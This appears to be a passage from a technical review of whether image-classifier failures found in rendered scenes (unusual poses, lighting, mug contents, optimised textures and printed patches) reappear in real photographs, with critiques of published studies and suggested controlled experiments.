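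The comparison with YOLOv3 is more informative because it includes renders that Inception-v3 got right. For 13 objects that YOLOv3 recognised well in ordinary views, it failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled and on 19% of those that Inception-v3 had confidently labelled correctly. All of these images were renders, so the comparison shows that the two models share many failures, but not that photographs of real objects in the same poses would cause them.

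### From misclassified photographs to renders

For the main real-world check, Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs from the internet, five for each object, that Inception-v3 had mislabelled. They used Photoshop to replace the object in each photograph with matching background, then added their own 3D model of the object, matching the original pose by hand.

Inception-v3 also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders where the photograph showed the object in an unusual way, and correctly labelled about 45% of those where the photograph looked like an ordinary ImageNet picture.

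Alcorn and colleagues started with failed photographs instead of failed renders, so neither figure is a reappearance rate. They estimated how many real failures a renderer would reproduce once someone had found the right pose. On these figures, it would reproduce nearly all of the failures in unusual views and about 55% of those in ordinary-looking ones.

The 98.3% is only slightly higher than the 97% failure rate for random renders. If almost every render fails, almost all the renders matched to failing photographs will fail too, whatever caused the photographs to fail. The 98.3% is consistent with one exception among about 60 photographs, or two among about 120. The 95% Wilson interval would be 91% to 99.7% in the first case and 94% to 99.5% in the second, and both include 97%.

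The two samples differ, however, in a way that favours Alcorn and colleagues. Their random renders included many objects far from the camera, against a plain background, whereas people who photograph an overturned bus usually fill much of the frame with it. Random rotations at that closer range would probably fail less than 97% of the time, so 98.3% may be well above the expected rate. The study lacks a control set of photographs that show objects in equally unusual poses but that Inception-v3 labels correctly. If far fewer renders of those poses failed, the match would be good evidence that the renderer reproduces the real failures.

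Alcorn and colleagues take the 45% to mean that their 3D models are easier to recognise than the real objects. This is plausible, because they had kept only models that Inception-v3 recognised well. The photographs had all been misclassified, some perhaps because of an odd paint job or a reflection that the 3D model didn't have.

Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83.2% of renders showing objects in common views on an empty background, but its accuracy was much lower on the renders matched to these photographs. The matched renders took their pose and background from the photographs, and one or the other made the objects harder to recognise.

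In a smaller comparison with closer counterparts, Alcorn and colleagues matched renders of 17 additional objects with photographs of the same make and model, such as a 2014 Mercedes-Benz coupé, producing 56 pairs. Inception-v3 gave the render and the photograph the same top label in 40 pairs (71.43%). This test is stricter than the agreement rate because two different wrong labels count as a mismatch. They had not chosen the photographs for being misclassified, so the figure describes how closely renders imitate photographs in general.

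Alcorn and colleagues also filmed a mobile phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella, and picked out frames that Inception-v3 mislabelled, although it recognised the same four objects in ordinary poses. The videos show that such failures also occur with real cameras, where differences between renders and photographs cannot be the cause. They don't measure how often this happens, because the frames were selected for failing and the poses had not been predicted from renders.

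### Viewpoints found from photographs of the object

Both experiments needed a 3D model of each object. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, removed this requirement by fitting a neural radiance field (NeRF) to photographs of the object, as Huang and colleagues later did for their printed objects. The search looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints by solving

$$\max_{p(v)} \; \mathbb{E}_{p(v)}\bigl[L(f(R(v)), y)\bigr] + \lambda\, H(p(v)).$$

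The viewpoint $v$ consists of three rotations and three shifts of the camera, $R(v)$ is the NeRF's render from that viewpoint, and $f$ is the classifier. The loss $L$ is high when the classifier gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. $H$ is the entropy of the distribution $p(v)$, which is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the entropy term, the best $p(v)$ would put all its probability on a single worst viewpoint.

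A region is more useful than a point for taking photographs, because a camera a few centimetres off will still be inside it and a flaw in the NeRF is unlikely to cause errors across the whole region.

Computing the gradient of the loss directly would have taken more than 300 GB of GPU memory for one 400 by 400 pixel image, so Dong and colleagues instead sampled 50 viewpoints at each step and moved the viewpoint distribution towards those with the highest loss. Over 100 steps, this took 5,000 renders per object.

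They first tested the method on 100 digital objects. They fitted a NeRF to pictures of each one, found the worst viewpoints in the NeRF, and then checked the central viewpoint in a picture of the original. That picture can only be another render, since the objects were digital, although they call it "real". The table shows how often the classifiers failed at the central viewpoint.

| What the camera could do | ResNet-50: NeRF | ResNet-50: original model | ViT-B/16: NeRF | ViT-B/16: original model |
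|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift only | 67% | 46% | 59% | 32% |
| Rotate only | 96% | 92% | 91% | 85% |
| Both | 98% | 91% | 92% | 88% |

Most failures caused by rotation persisted when the renderer changed, but many of those caused by shifting the camera did not. The entropy term also helped, since removing it lowers the last row from 96% to 87% for ResNet-50 and from 91% to 77% for ViT-B/16, which uses the newer transformer design. The classifiers failed on only about 20% of the pictures used to fit the NeRFs, so these viewpoints were much harder than usual ones.

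Random search over the same range of shifts and rotations produced failures in 54% of cases for ResNet-50, far below the 97% for random poses in the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues. The objects and classifiers differ, but a narrower range of viewpoints probably explains much of the gap. A figure such as 98.3% is therefore hard to judge without a baseline from similar viewpoints.

Dong and colleagues also applied ViewFool to real objects. Their illustrations include a chair, a keyboard, a traffic light and a street sign, each photographed from an ordinary viewpoint and from one the search found. ResNet-50 labelled the ordinary views correctly but mislabelled the others, with labels including "canoe" and "cinema". These four examples show that the search can lead a photographer to a failure, but not how often. To measure that, one could take random photographs inside and outside the predicted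 region and count the errors in each set.

### Training on the bad viewpoints

If rendered failures reflect a real weakness, a classifier trained to overcome them should improve on photographs too. Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet this way. Its error rate on random poses of the 30 training objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but it had mostly learned those particular objects and still mislabelled 89.2% of the poses of seven new ones.

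*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 digital objects from 100 categories. It also replaced ViewFool's single region of viewpoints with a mixture of up to 15, because an object can have several separate groups of viewpoints that cause misclassification. These regions were similar for objects of the same category, such as four different sofas. If that also holds for real furniture, an experimenter could search with a digital sofa and photograph a different, real one, without making an exact copy.

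After training, ResNet-50's accuracy on renders from the worst viewpoints rose from 9.0% to 59.6%. The gains on real images were much smaller. Ruan and colleagues tested the classifier on Objectron, a collection of videos of everyday objects.

| Objectron category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shoe | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| Camera | 81.4% | 86.9% |
| Mug | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Chair | 38.8% | 39.8% |
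| Computer | 60.2% | 63.4% |

These results don't settle whether the rendered failures were real. People usually film objects such as mugs from ordinary angles, so the videos may contain few of the viewpoints that the training targeted. Alternatively, the classifier may have learned partly to handle the look of the renders, which would not help with videos. Results on MIRO, a collection whose viewpoints are spread over a sphere, give some support to the first explanation. Accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points on MIRO, from 57.4% to 65.9%, compared with 1.4 points on CO3D, which lacks such coverage.

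*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, an extended account of this work, adds a mathematical guarantee that bears on camera alignment. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) averages the classifier's output over random viewpoints around the intended one, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the leading label then has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the averaged classifier's label cannot change within a distance of

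$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

from that viewpoint, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the camera can rotate about only one axis, with $\sigma$ = 5°, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1. The label is then safe within about 6.4°, which would cover a fair amount of hand movement. But the guarantee concerns the NeRF's renders, and a photograph from exactly the right place could still get a different label.

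### Newer models in unusual poses

Viewpoint remained a problem for larger classifiers, at least in renders. Ruan and colleagues tested 40 ImageNet classifiers on about 100,000 renders from bad viewpoints. Transformers did better than older designs, and larger versions of a design did better than smaller ones. The best classifier without special training, a large transformer called ViT-H, got only 29.4% right. A smaller transformer got 75.5% right after training on bad viewpoints.

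Researchers have since turned to general-purpose models, which people adapt to many tasks. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examines how unstable such vision models are when the viewpoint changes. The closest experiment on vision-language models in restaged scenes is Sorokin and Friedl's, which used people and a doll in a real car. Their task differs from recognising a single household object on its side, and the classifier results can't be converted into a failure rate for the leading models of 2026.

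A restaging test of a current model could reuse the code, 3D models and lighting maps that Leclerc and colleagues released. It would need new failures, because a pose that misled ResNet-18 in 2021 may not mislead a much stronger model. If the new model fails on 1% of renders, finding five failures for an object takes only about 500 renders. But a larger share of such rare failures may depend on chance details, so the reappearance rate could fall even if the graphics were perfect.

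Before taking the photographs, the experimenter would also need to decide how to mark the answers. ImageNet classifiers choose from a fixed list, but a vision-language model might describe a hammer as "a metal tool lying on its side", which could be marked right or wrong.

### Why light is harder to copy than pose

Lighting has to be recorded separately. For their digital studio, Leclerc and colleagues used a high-resolution HDRI (high dynamic range image) map, a panorama in which each pixel stores how much light arrives from that direction. Its brightness range is wide enough to record both a lamp and a dark corner. The renderer treats each pixel as a small, distant light.

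The light that leaves a point on an object towards the camera is then

$$L_o(\omega_o) = \int f(\omega_i, \omega_o)\, L_i(\omega_i) \cos\theta_i \, d\omega_i.$$

$L_i(\omega_i)$ is the light the map gives for direction $\omega_i$, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between that direction and the surface normal. The material function $f$ gives the share of light from $\omega_i$ that leaves towards $\omega_o$.

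For a matte bowl, $f$ is about the same in all directions, so each point shows an average over half of the room. For polished metal, $f$ is close to zero except near the mirror direction, so each point shows one small part of the room. If a window frame is slightly out of place in the map, the error will hardly show on the bowl but will be visible in a hammer's reflection. This, along with any errors in their textures, could explain why metallic objects matched less well in the studio.

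Lighting is harder to reproduce than pose. Six numbers specify a pose, and the outlines in a phone app show when it is right. A lighting map of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels covers about two million directions, with a value for each of three colours, and the outlines don't show whether the brightness is right. Phones also adjust exposure and white balance automatically, so two photographs can differ in brightness even when the light has not changed.

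An environment map is strictly correct only at the point where it was recorded. If a small lamp hangs 2 metres from that point and the experimenter places the object half a metre closer to the lamp, the real object receives (2/1.5)², or 1.78 times as much light from it. The lighting in the render doesn't change, because the map represents the lamp as infinitely far away. The photographer standing next to the object also changes the real lighting by blocking some light and reflecting some.

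A scanner can record a highlight as part of an object's surface color. The renderer then keeps that highlight and adds a new one from the studio lamp.

An HDRI map usually supplies both the lighting and the background, so changing the scene changes both. The drop in accuracy between the factory yard and the grey pier therefore can't be attributed to the background alone. Separating the two effects would require lighting the object with one map and showing another behind it.

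Real light is easier to study than pose in one respect, because an experimenter can keep the object and camera fixed and switch a lamp on or off without changing anything else. Comparing the two photographs isolates the effect of the light better than comparing a photograph with a render. Working from photographs to renders, as in the internet experiment, might therefore suit lighting better than the reverse.

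### Lighting failures found in simulation

Alcorn and colleagues rendered their random poses under bright, medium and dark lighting, always with white light from a lamp pointing straight down. For each object, they took the largest difference in accuracy between any two settings. The median difference was 2.29 percentage points, and they concluded that accuracy was low in all three settings.

That conclusion is sound, but the test provides little evidence of how much light matters. The median accuracy was only 3.09%, so a difference of 2.29 points is large in relative terms. The classifier already failed on nearly all the poses, so changing the light could cause few new failures. A better test would start with poses that the classifier gets right and then change the light.

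In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) started with correctly labelled renders. They altered either the pixels directly or the surface angles, light or material of the 3D scene, looking for changes that made AlexNet and ResNet-34 fail. They let no pixel change by more than 18 steps out of 255, so that people would hardly notice.

| What the search altered | AlexNet failed | ResNet-34 failed |
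|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 99.6% |
| Surface angles | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Light | 29.6% | 14.2% |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% |
| Surface angles, light and material together | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Changing the light had a weak effect because a lamp affects many pixels at once, whereas changing the surface angles can alter one small spot at a time. The same method, changing only the light, altered a question-answering program's answers about simple 3D scenes in 48.7% of cases. All these rates are for almost invisible changes, so they don't show how often a classifier would fail under a bare bulb or a low sun.

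Zeng and colleagues also used Blender with a simpler scene description, in which five numbers set the brightness of the surroundings and the brightness and position of one lamp. The search could change these numbers and the object's colour, rotation and position. With a limited number of attempts, it succeeded for 14 of 102 images with AlexNet and 6 of 102 with ResNet-34.

A single lamp is easy to set up, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that a finely controlled robot could in theory reproduce such scenes. But the changes are so small that ordinary errors would hide them. In the first experiment, the successful changes in light altered the picture by only about 3% of the full brightness range, and a phone's automatic exposure could easily alter it by more.

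Zeng and colleagues had fine-tuned the classifiers on renders of the same kind as the test images. Photographs are unfamiliar to such classifiers, so a failure on a restaged photograph might be due to the change from renders to photographs rather than to the lighting. The researchers tested no real scenes, and acknowledged in their conclusion that such tests were needed.

Other experiments include photographs of ordinary objects under different lights. In Lou and colleagues' camouflage tests, YOLOv3 detected the ordinary model car about equally well in strong, normal and low light. This result covers only one car and one detector, and no simulation had predicted a failure, but it suggests that moderate changes in brightness alone need not matter much.

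*When Lighting Deceives* (2025) argues that earlier tests of vision-language models neglected natural changes in light, concentrating instead on altered pixels and difficult details such as counting. Its method changes the lighting of a scene to find conditions that mislead the model. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) covers lighting that an attacker could set up in the real world.

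Lighting designed to mislead a model is comparable to an optimised texture, even when the object is ordinary. To study accidental failures, an experimenter would have to restrict the search to everyday lighting, such as a single lamp to one side or sunlight through a window, and then photograph the object under both lighting that causes the failure and lighting that does not.

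## What a match between render and photograph proves about shortcuts

Suppose a classifier mislabels a render of a mug. An experimenter restages the scene, and the classifier mislabels the photograph too. The argument from this match goes as follows:

1. The classifier fails on the render.
2. The photograph contains no rendering artefacts, because a real camera took it.
3. The classifier also fails on the photograph.
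4. Therefore, rendering alone does not explain the failure.

This conclusion is modest. It is tempting to go further and say that the classifier uses a shortcut, but that takes another experiment.

### Whether the two failures share a cause

A photograph of an ordinary restaged object contains no rendering artefacts, even though rendering was used to help choose the scene. But photographs have oddities of their own. A studio can have a bare backdrop and hard lamps that are rare in the training photographs, and a 3D print has the sheen of plastic.

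The camera can also cause errors. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, photographed a water bottle twice, a second apart, without touching the phone in between. MobileNetV2, a small classifier, labelled one picture "water bottle" and the other "bubble". They then showed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks on a monitor in a dark room and photographed the screen with five phones. The classifier's accuracy was similar for all five, at 59% to 64%. But for 14% to 17% of the pictures, it was right with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other.

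A classifier can get a render and its photograph wrong for different reasons. It might misclassify a rendered hammer because the handle looks like plastic, and the photographed one because a lamp's reflection hides the head. The experimenter would count this as a match, although correcting the handle in the 3D model would not fix the error on the photograph.

If both pictures get the same wrong label, a shared cause is more likely, especially if the label is unusual. Two unrelated faults would rarely both make a classifier with 1,000 categories label a mug "pill bottle", though they could more easily both make it choose "cup". Comparing failure rates over many pairs can reveal coincidence, but it can't establish the cause of any single match.

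If a classifier fails on a photograph, the failure is real whatever caused it, and the photograph alone is enough to show that. A match with the render adds some evidence that rendering can be used to find such failures.

### From a real failure to a shortcut

To blame a failure on a shortcut, an experimenter has to show that the classifier's output depends on the suspected feature and that the feature correlates with the label in the training data. A matched render and photograph show neither, because the suspected feature is the same in both.

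The suspected shortcut in the case of the overturned bus is that the classifier relies on the usual viewpoint. But turning the bus over can also hide the windows and yellow panels, which are good evidence that something is a school bus. Either cause would make the failure appear in both the render and the photograph. One could test which is responsible by leaving the bus upright and turning the camera upside down. The same side of the bus would stay visible, and only the orientation of the bus, road and sky in the picture would change.

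In general, the experimenter has to change the suspected feature physically and hold everything else fixed. A well-known example involves CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. According to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Alec Radford noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and suggested attacks with written words once it was clear that CLIP used text to classify images. The test needed only a pen and paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows an apple with and without a handwritten "iPod" note, and reports that CLIP classified the apple with the note as an iPod.

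The note also covers part of the apple, so a blank note in the same place would be the proper control. In this case the predicted label is strong evidence that the writing caused the error, since covering part of an apple is unlikely to make it look like an iPod in particular.

### The coffee mug

Leclerc and colleagues ran a similar test in simulation. ResNet-18 had recognised their rendered coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. Mugs in ImageNet's photographs usually contain coffee, so the researchers suspected that the classifier was partly responding to the coffee. They wrote a tool that fills the rendered mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and rendered it in their digital studio from viewpoints that show the inside.

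The label stayed the same for all mixtures at only 20.7% of viewpoints. The label "coffee mug" was most likely when the mug contained coffee, and diluting the coffee with water or milk shifted the labels towards "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle".

Since only the liquid changed, this is good evidence that ResNet-18 responds to the contents of the rendered mug. The 20.7% figure is weaker evidence of how strongly it responds. A viewpoint counts as constant only if every mixture gets the same label, so the figure falls as the number of mixtures rises. If each of 15 further mixtures had an independent 10% chance of changing the label, only about 21% of viewpoints would stay constant.

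A change from one wrong label to another also counts, and there may have been many of these, because ResNet-18 mislabelled most renders of the mug even in simple poses. It would help to know how often the label changes when someone repaints the mug or moves a lamp instead. The direction of the change is better evidence than its frequency, because instability alone should not make a classifier predict "coffee mug" more often when the mug contains coffee.

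Leclerc and colleagues report no such test with a real mug. They used studio photographs to test the mug's pose but not its contents, so the liquid result depends on how accurately Blender renders liquids. Real milk scatters light below its surface, and real water shows the bottom of the mug through reflections of the room.

A physical version would need little equipment. The experimenter fixes the mug to a table and the phone to a stand, locks the phone's exposure, focus and white balance, and blocks out daylight. Then they fill the mug to the same line with cold water, milk or black coffee, in random order, using a tube so that the mug doesn't move. They also photograph it empty. Each filling needs several photographs, because two photographs can get different labels even when nobody has touched the phone.

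The experimenter has to repeat the whole series from a range of viewpoints, including a few where the camera is too low to see the liquid. If the label still seems to depend on the filling at those low viewpoints, something else must have changed, such as the position of the mug.

It would be wasteful to record only the labels. If $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to "coffee mug", a more sensitive score is

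$$s = \log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the effect of coffee at viewpoint $v$ is

$$\Delta_v = \bar{s}_{v,\text{coffee}} - \bar{s}_{v,\text{water}},$$

where the bars are averages over the repeated photographs. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 with coffee and 0.6 with water. The label is "coffee mug" both times, but $\Delta_v$ is about 1.8. The experimenter can then check whether that is large compared with the variation between repeated photographs of the same filling.

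| Result in the photographs | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| "Coffee mug" with coffee, other labels with water and milk | The classifier relies on the coffee in photographs too |
| The label depends on the filling, but coffee does not favour "coffee mug" | The classifier responds to the contents, but not in the way that ImageNet's full mugs would suggest |
| Always "coffee mug", with a clearly higher score for coffee | The classifier relies on the coffee, but too weakly to change the label |
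| Always "coffee mug", with equal scores | There is no sign of reliance on coffee, and the effect in the renders probably came from the rendering |
| Always the same wrong label, with equal scores | Something else about the mug or the room causes the failure |
| Different labels for repeated photographs of one filling | The mug is a borderline case, and only the average scores are informative |

If the label is always wrong and the scores are equal, every failed render will have a failed photograph. The reappearance rate would be 100%, but the photographs would still provide no evidence that coffee matters.

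A positive result would not show whether the classifier responds to coffee or to any dark circle inside a rim. The experimenter could test this by placing a matt black disc in the mug at the height of the liquid. If the disc has the same effect on the classifier as coffee, the classifier is responding to the dark circle. This would still be a shortcut, since an object can be a mug without having a dark circle inside it.

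### Optimised textures and printed patches

The argument from a match is harder to apply to an optimised texture, because the computed pattern is printed on the object and so appears in the photograph too. When Inception-v3 labels the printed turtle "rifle", this shows that the pattern also works on photographs, but it isn't evidence that the classifier fails on ordinary turtles. The classifier labelled the control prints correctly every time.

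The turtle is in one respect better evidence than a restaged mug, because the optimised turtle and its control print differ only in their surface pattern. Comparing them physically tests a single change and shows that the pattern causes the wrong label. But the pattern is very detailed, and the comparison doesn't show which part of it is responsible, or whether that part has anything to do with rifles in the training photographs.

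Some researchers think that such patterns can reveal features the classifier really uses. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, argue for this with patches that people can describe. An ordinary optimised patch often looks like coloured noise. To avoid this, they left the pixels alone and adjusted the internal values of BigGAN, a neural network that generates pictures of ImageNet categories. The patches then tended to contain recognisable shapes. The optimisation solves

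$$\arg\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\bigl[L(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)), y^*) + L_{reg}(A(x,\delta,t,l))\bigr].$$

Here $\delta$ is the change inside the generator, and $A$ is the photograph $x$ with the patch added at position $l$ under a random distortion $t$. $L$ is low when the classifier $C$, a ResNet-50, gives the chosen wrong label $y^*$. $L_{reg}$ penalises fine noise. For "disguised" patches, it also penalises looking unrealistic or resembling the target category.

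Casper and colleagues made 100 disguised patches, printed the ten that worked best digitally, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a spatula and a toaster. ResNet-50 labelled all nine objects correctly without a patch. With a patch beside the object, it gave the wrong label the patch was designed to produce an average probability of 31.2%, more than half the digital figure. The standard deviation was 31.8 percentage points, so some combinations worked far better than others. The 90 photographs reuse the same ten patches and nine objects, so they are not 90 independent tests.

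When Casper and colleagues digitally pasted in ordinary photographs of the target category as patches, the classifier's average probability for that category was only 0.24%. So the optimised patches contain something that affects the classifier much more strongly than an ordinary picture of the target does. It could be the shapes that people see in them or details that people overlook.

Casper and colleagues looked for natural objects that resembled their patches. Patches that made ResNet-50 label bees as flies contained coloured circles, so the researchers pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. ResNet-50 had given "bee" a probability of 55%, but with the traffic light added it gave "fly" 97%. A traffic light contains no computed pattern, so this result is much better evidence than the patches that coloured circles push ResNet-50 towards "fly".

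However, they did this test only digitally, and with different patches from the printed ones. For most of the category pairs they tried up to ten natural pictures, and they showed the six photographs out of 50 in which the target's probability rose most. The examples show that such errors happen, but not how often. A physical version could photograph a mounted bee beside a toy traffic light, and then beside the same toy with its lamps painted over. If ResNet-50 predicted "fly" only when the coloured lamps were visible, it would be relying on them in photographs as well.

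Even then, the coloured circles might not be a shortcut in the sense used here, which requires that they tend to appear with flies in the training data. Casper and colleagues also generated images to maximise the "fly" score without a bee in the picture, and saw little in them that resembled traffic lights. The circles may affect the classification only when a bee is present, and perhaps no training photograph showed them with a fly.

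A feature that the classifier uses may also be sensible. The same method showed that ResNet-50 associates barber-pole stripes with barbershops and a particular type of skin with bikinis. Casper and colleagues consider only the first association desirable.

### Whether people can see the target in the pattern

One printed patch was disguised as a crane and meant to produce the label "pufferfish". Casper and colleagues say it clearly shows a crane, but they also noticed pufferfish-like colours and markings, which may stand out more when the patch is small. They concede that a patch resembling its target is arguably not adversarial. Similarly, the label "rifle" would be less surprising if the turtle's texture looked like parts of a rifle.

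Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested this idea in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, using objects that Athalye and colleagues had made. In their Experiment 7, each of 400 people saw 53 of 106 rendered objects, such as an orange with a texture that made Inception-v3 label it "power drill". For each object, they guessed which of two labels the machine had given. One was the incorrect label it had actually given, and the other was taken at random from another object in the set. Each label came with five example photographs. Eighty-three percent of the participants picked the machine's label more often than chance, and participants as a group did so for 78% of the objects.

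These figures are less impressive than they sound. A person who guesses on all 53 objects has an even chance of matching the machine on at least 27, which counts as above chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the average participant agreed with the machine on 59.55% of the objects, against 50% for guessing. If people always chose the machine's label when they saw a resemblance and guessed otherwise, they would have seen one in only about 19% of the objects.

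How often people agree with a classifier also depends on the other labels they are offered. Dujmović and colleagues tested people on flat patterns that a classifier labels as familiar objects. It labels one pattern, which contains a fluorescent orange curve, "volcano". When the three alternatives were random labels, people agreed with the classifier 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives also fitted the pattern, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance. They didn't repeat this with the 3D objects, but people may have used similar clues there, such as colour.

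Zhou and Firestone also used only objects that the classifier had mislabeled with over 95% confidence from at least three views, and they showed people the three best views. Everyone saw renders on a screen, so the test did not measure how the printed objects look.

Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but nobody thinks it is one. They don't claim that people would mistake the orange for a power drill. An ImageNet classifier can't express the distinction because it has to choose a label from its list. On this view, a texture can contain a real feature of the target category and still produce an absurd label.

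The human tests support this for some textures, but only weakly, and they can't rule out features that predict the label but that people don't notice. A more direct test would be to paint the suspected feature by hand onto an ordinary printed turtle, for instance a few marks that people think look like a rifle's stock. If the classifier labels this turtle "rifle", but not one with different marks in the same colours, then it uses those marks. If only the full computed texture gets the label "rifle", the marks that people noticed probably aren't the cause.

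### When the failure does not reappear

If a classifier mislabels a render but labels the matched photograph correctly, the cause may be a rendering artefact, such as skin or metal that looks wrong. The photograph may instead be an imperfect copy of the render, with the object turned a few degrees too far or a lamp too bright. Or the scene may be borderline, so that almost any small change could flip the label.

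Borderline cases are probably common. In the tests by Cidon and colleagues, most of the pictures that got different labels from different phones had low confidence scores, about as low for the right labels as for the wrong ones. But the classifier was sometimes very confident with one phone and not with another, so a high score doesn't prove that a case is stable.

If 15% of the pictures got mixed results from the five phones, two phones would disagree on about 6% to 9% of pictures on average, with no renderer involved. When one phone differs from the other four, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, and when the phones split two against three, 6 of the 10 do. Some of the disagreement that Leclerc and colleagues found between renders and photographs could therefore come from the camera, although their classifier and scenes were different.

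The experimenter can identify a borderline case by rendering the scene again with tiny random changes and taking several more photographs. An imperfect copy is better identified by adjusting the render than by continuing to move the object. The experimenter works out from the photograph where the camera and object actually were, records the light again, and renders that scene. If the classifier gets the new render right, the original photograph was probably a poor copy. If it still gets it wrong, the cause is more likely to be an artefact.

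| Extra test | Borderline case | Imperfect copy | Rendering artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Render again with tiny changes | Labels vary | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong |
| Photograph again without moving anything | Labels may vary | Mostly right | Mostly right |
| Render the scene as it was actually photographed | Labels vary | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |

If an artefact seems likely, file processing is the easiest kind to check. Cidon and colleagues saved the same photographs at three levels of JPEG compression, and 7.6% of them were labelled correctly at one level and incorrectly at another. When they used two programs to convert raw camera files into pictures, the share was 14%. The render should therefore go through the same compression as the photograph before anyone blames the 3D model.

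The experimenter can also display the failed render on a monitor and photograph the screen, much as Cidon and colleagues did with ordinary pictures. If the classifier labels the new image correctly, the failure probably depended on fine pixel details that the screen and camera removed. If it still fails, the cause is more likely to be something visible, such as the material or the shading. Photographing a screen can also cause errors, so the correctly labelled photograph has to go through the same process as a control.

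When a render has a visible artefact, the experimenter can improve the texture, shape and lighting one at a time to see which correction restores the right label. The failure is then evidence of a flaw in the 3D model rather than in the classifier. In a borderline case, the classifier may well fail on the next photograph of the same scene, so one correct photograph is not enough to dismiss the failure.

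## What physical replication costs and what control it gives up

Physical experiments rarely yield enough photographs for most of the checks that would explain a match or a mismatch. Alcorn and colleagues rendered each of their 30 objects a million times under each of three lighting settings, for a total of 90 million renders. Leclerc and colleagues took ten photographs of each restaged object, and Athalye and colleagues took 100 of each printed one.

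Having fewer photographs than renders matters most for rare outcomes. Inception-v3 correctly labelled 0.29% of the renders of a jeep, or about 8,700 images, which is enough to see which poses it can handle. If the same rate held for photographs from random poses, a set of 100 would have a 75% chance of containing no correctly labelled image.

### Time, labour and money

Rendering speeds vary. Alcorn and colleagues used a fast graphics engine and a plain background, but the detailed studio scene used by Leclerc and colleagues took about 15 seconds per image. Rendering one image at a time would produce 240 an hour, perhaps ten or twenty times as many as a careful photographer could take. The larger advantage came from running many machines in parallel. Together they produced around 100 images a second, or about 360,000 an hour, which implies about 1,500 renders in progress at any moment.

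Most of the human labour in rendering comes before the first image, in finding or scanning the objects, correcting their textures and building the scene. After that, testing a new idea takes little work. One member of the team suspected that coffee in the mug might matter and had the finished result in less than a day. Physical restaging is laborious partly because it needs both the digital scene and the real one.

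Prices are harder to compare. Athalye and colleagues call their 3D printing low-cost but give no figure, and they thank a company, ZVerse, for financial and technical support with it. For an experiment with $K$ optimised textures and $N$ photographs, the cost of the physical part is roughly

$$K(c_{opt} + c_{control}) + N\,t\,w,$$

where $c_{opt}$ and $c_{control}$ are the prices of an optimised print and its control print, $t$ is the time per photograph and $w$ is the photographer's hourly wage. An extra photograph of an existing print adds only a few minutes' wages, while an extra texture adds two prints. Budgets therefore favour many photographs of a few objects, although more objects would usually make the result more informative.

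### Lost controls and partial remedies

A renderer places the object exactly where the file specifies. A person with a phone and an alignment overlay gets close, but at one metre, placing the camera 3.5 cm too far to the left changes the viewing angle by 2°. An inexpensive turntable marked in degrees fixes one of the three rotations. A robot arm can also repeat the camera's position and tilt, but someone has to measure where the arm is relative to the object, and measure again whenever either is moved. It often takes less work to accept the error, work out the real pose from the photograph and render that pose.

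The lens also has to match the virtual camera, which in Alcorn and colleagues' experiments had an angle of view of about 16°, similar to a telephoto lens. A phone's main camera has a much wider view, so the photographer would need to stand further back and crop the picture. Standing closer to fill the frame with the object would make its nearer parts look too large.

Changing one thing at a time is also difficult with physical objects. Alcorn and colleagues used 1.8 million renders to vary one pose parameter at a time, which would take 30,000 hours at one photograph a minute. Moving a real camera can also move the photographer's shadow, and swapping one printed object for another can leave the new one in a different position. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows photographs from physical comparisons of attacks in which the viewing angle and shadows differ between the attacks.

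With a fixed camera and a motorised turntable, the experimenter can vary one rotation alone, though the object then also turns relative to the lamps. For other comparisons, the experimenter can switch between conditions in random order, so slow changes in the room affect all of them about equally. This requires more handling, and each swap takes time and can disturb the alignment.

Indoors, blackout curtains, fixed lamps and locked camera settings make the light fairly repeatable. Photographing a colour chart (a card with patches of known colours) at the start and end of each session takes little time and reveals changes in brightness or tint. Software can correct these changes, but it can't restore a highlight or shadow that has moved. Outdoors, the sun moves about 15° an hour, so the experimenter should take the photographs to be compared within minutes of each other, which limits how many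 conditions fit into one session.

Copies of a texture file are identical, but prints of it vary in colour. Testing several prints would show how much this variation matters, but each extra print adds its full price. Athalye and colleagues expected that a more accurate printer, or a more detailed model of its colours, would have let them use a less visible pattern.

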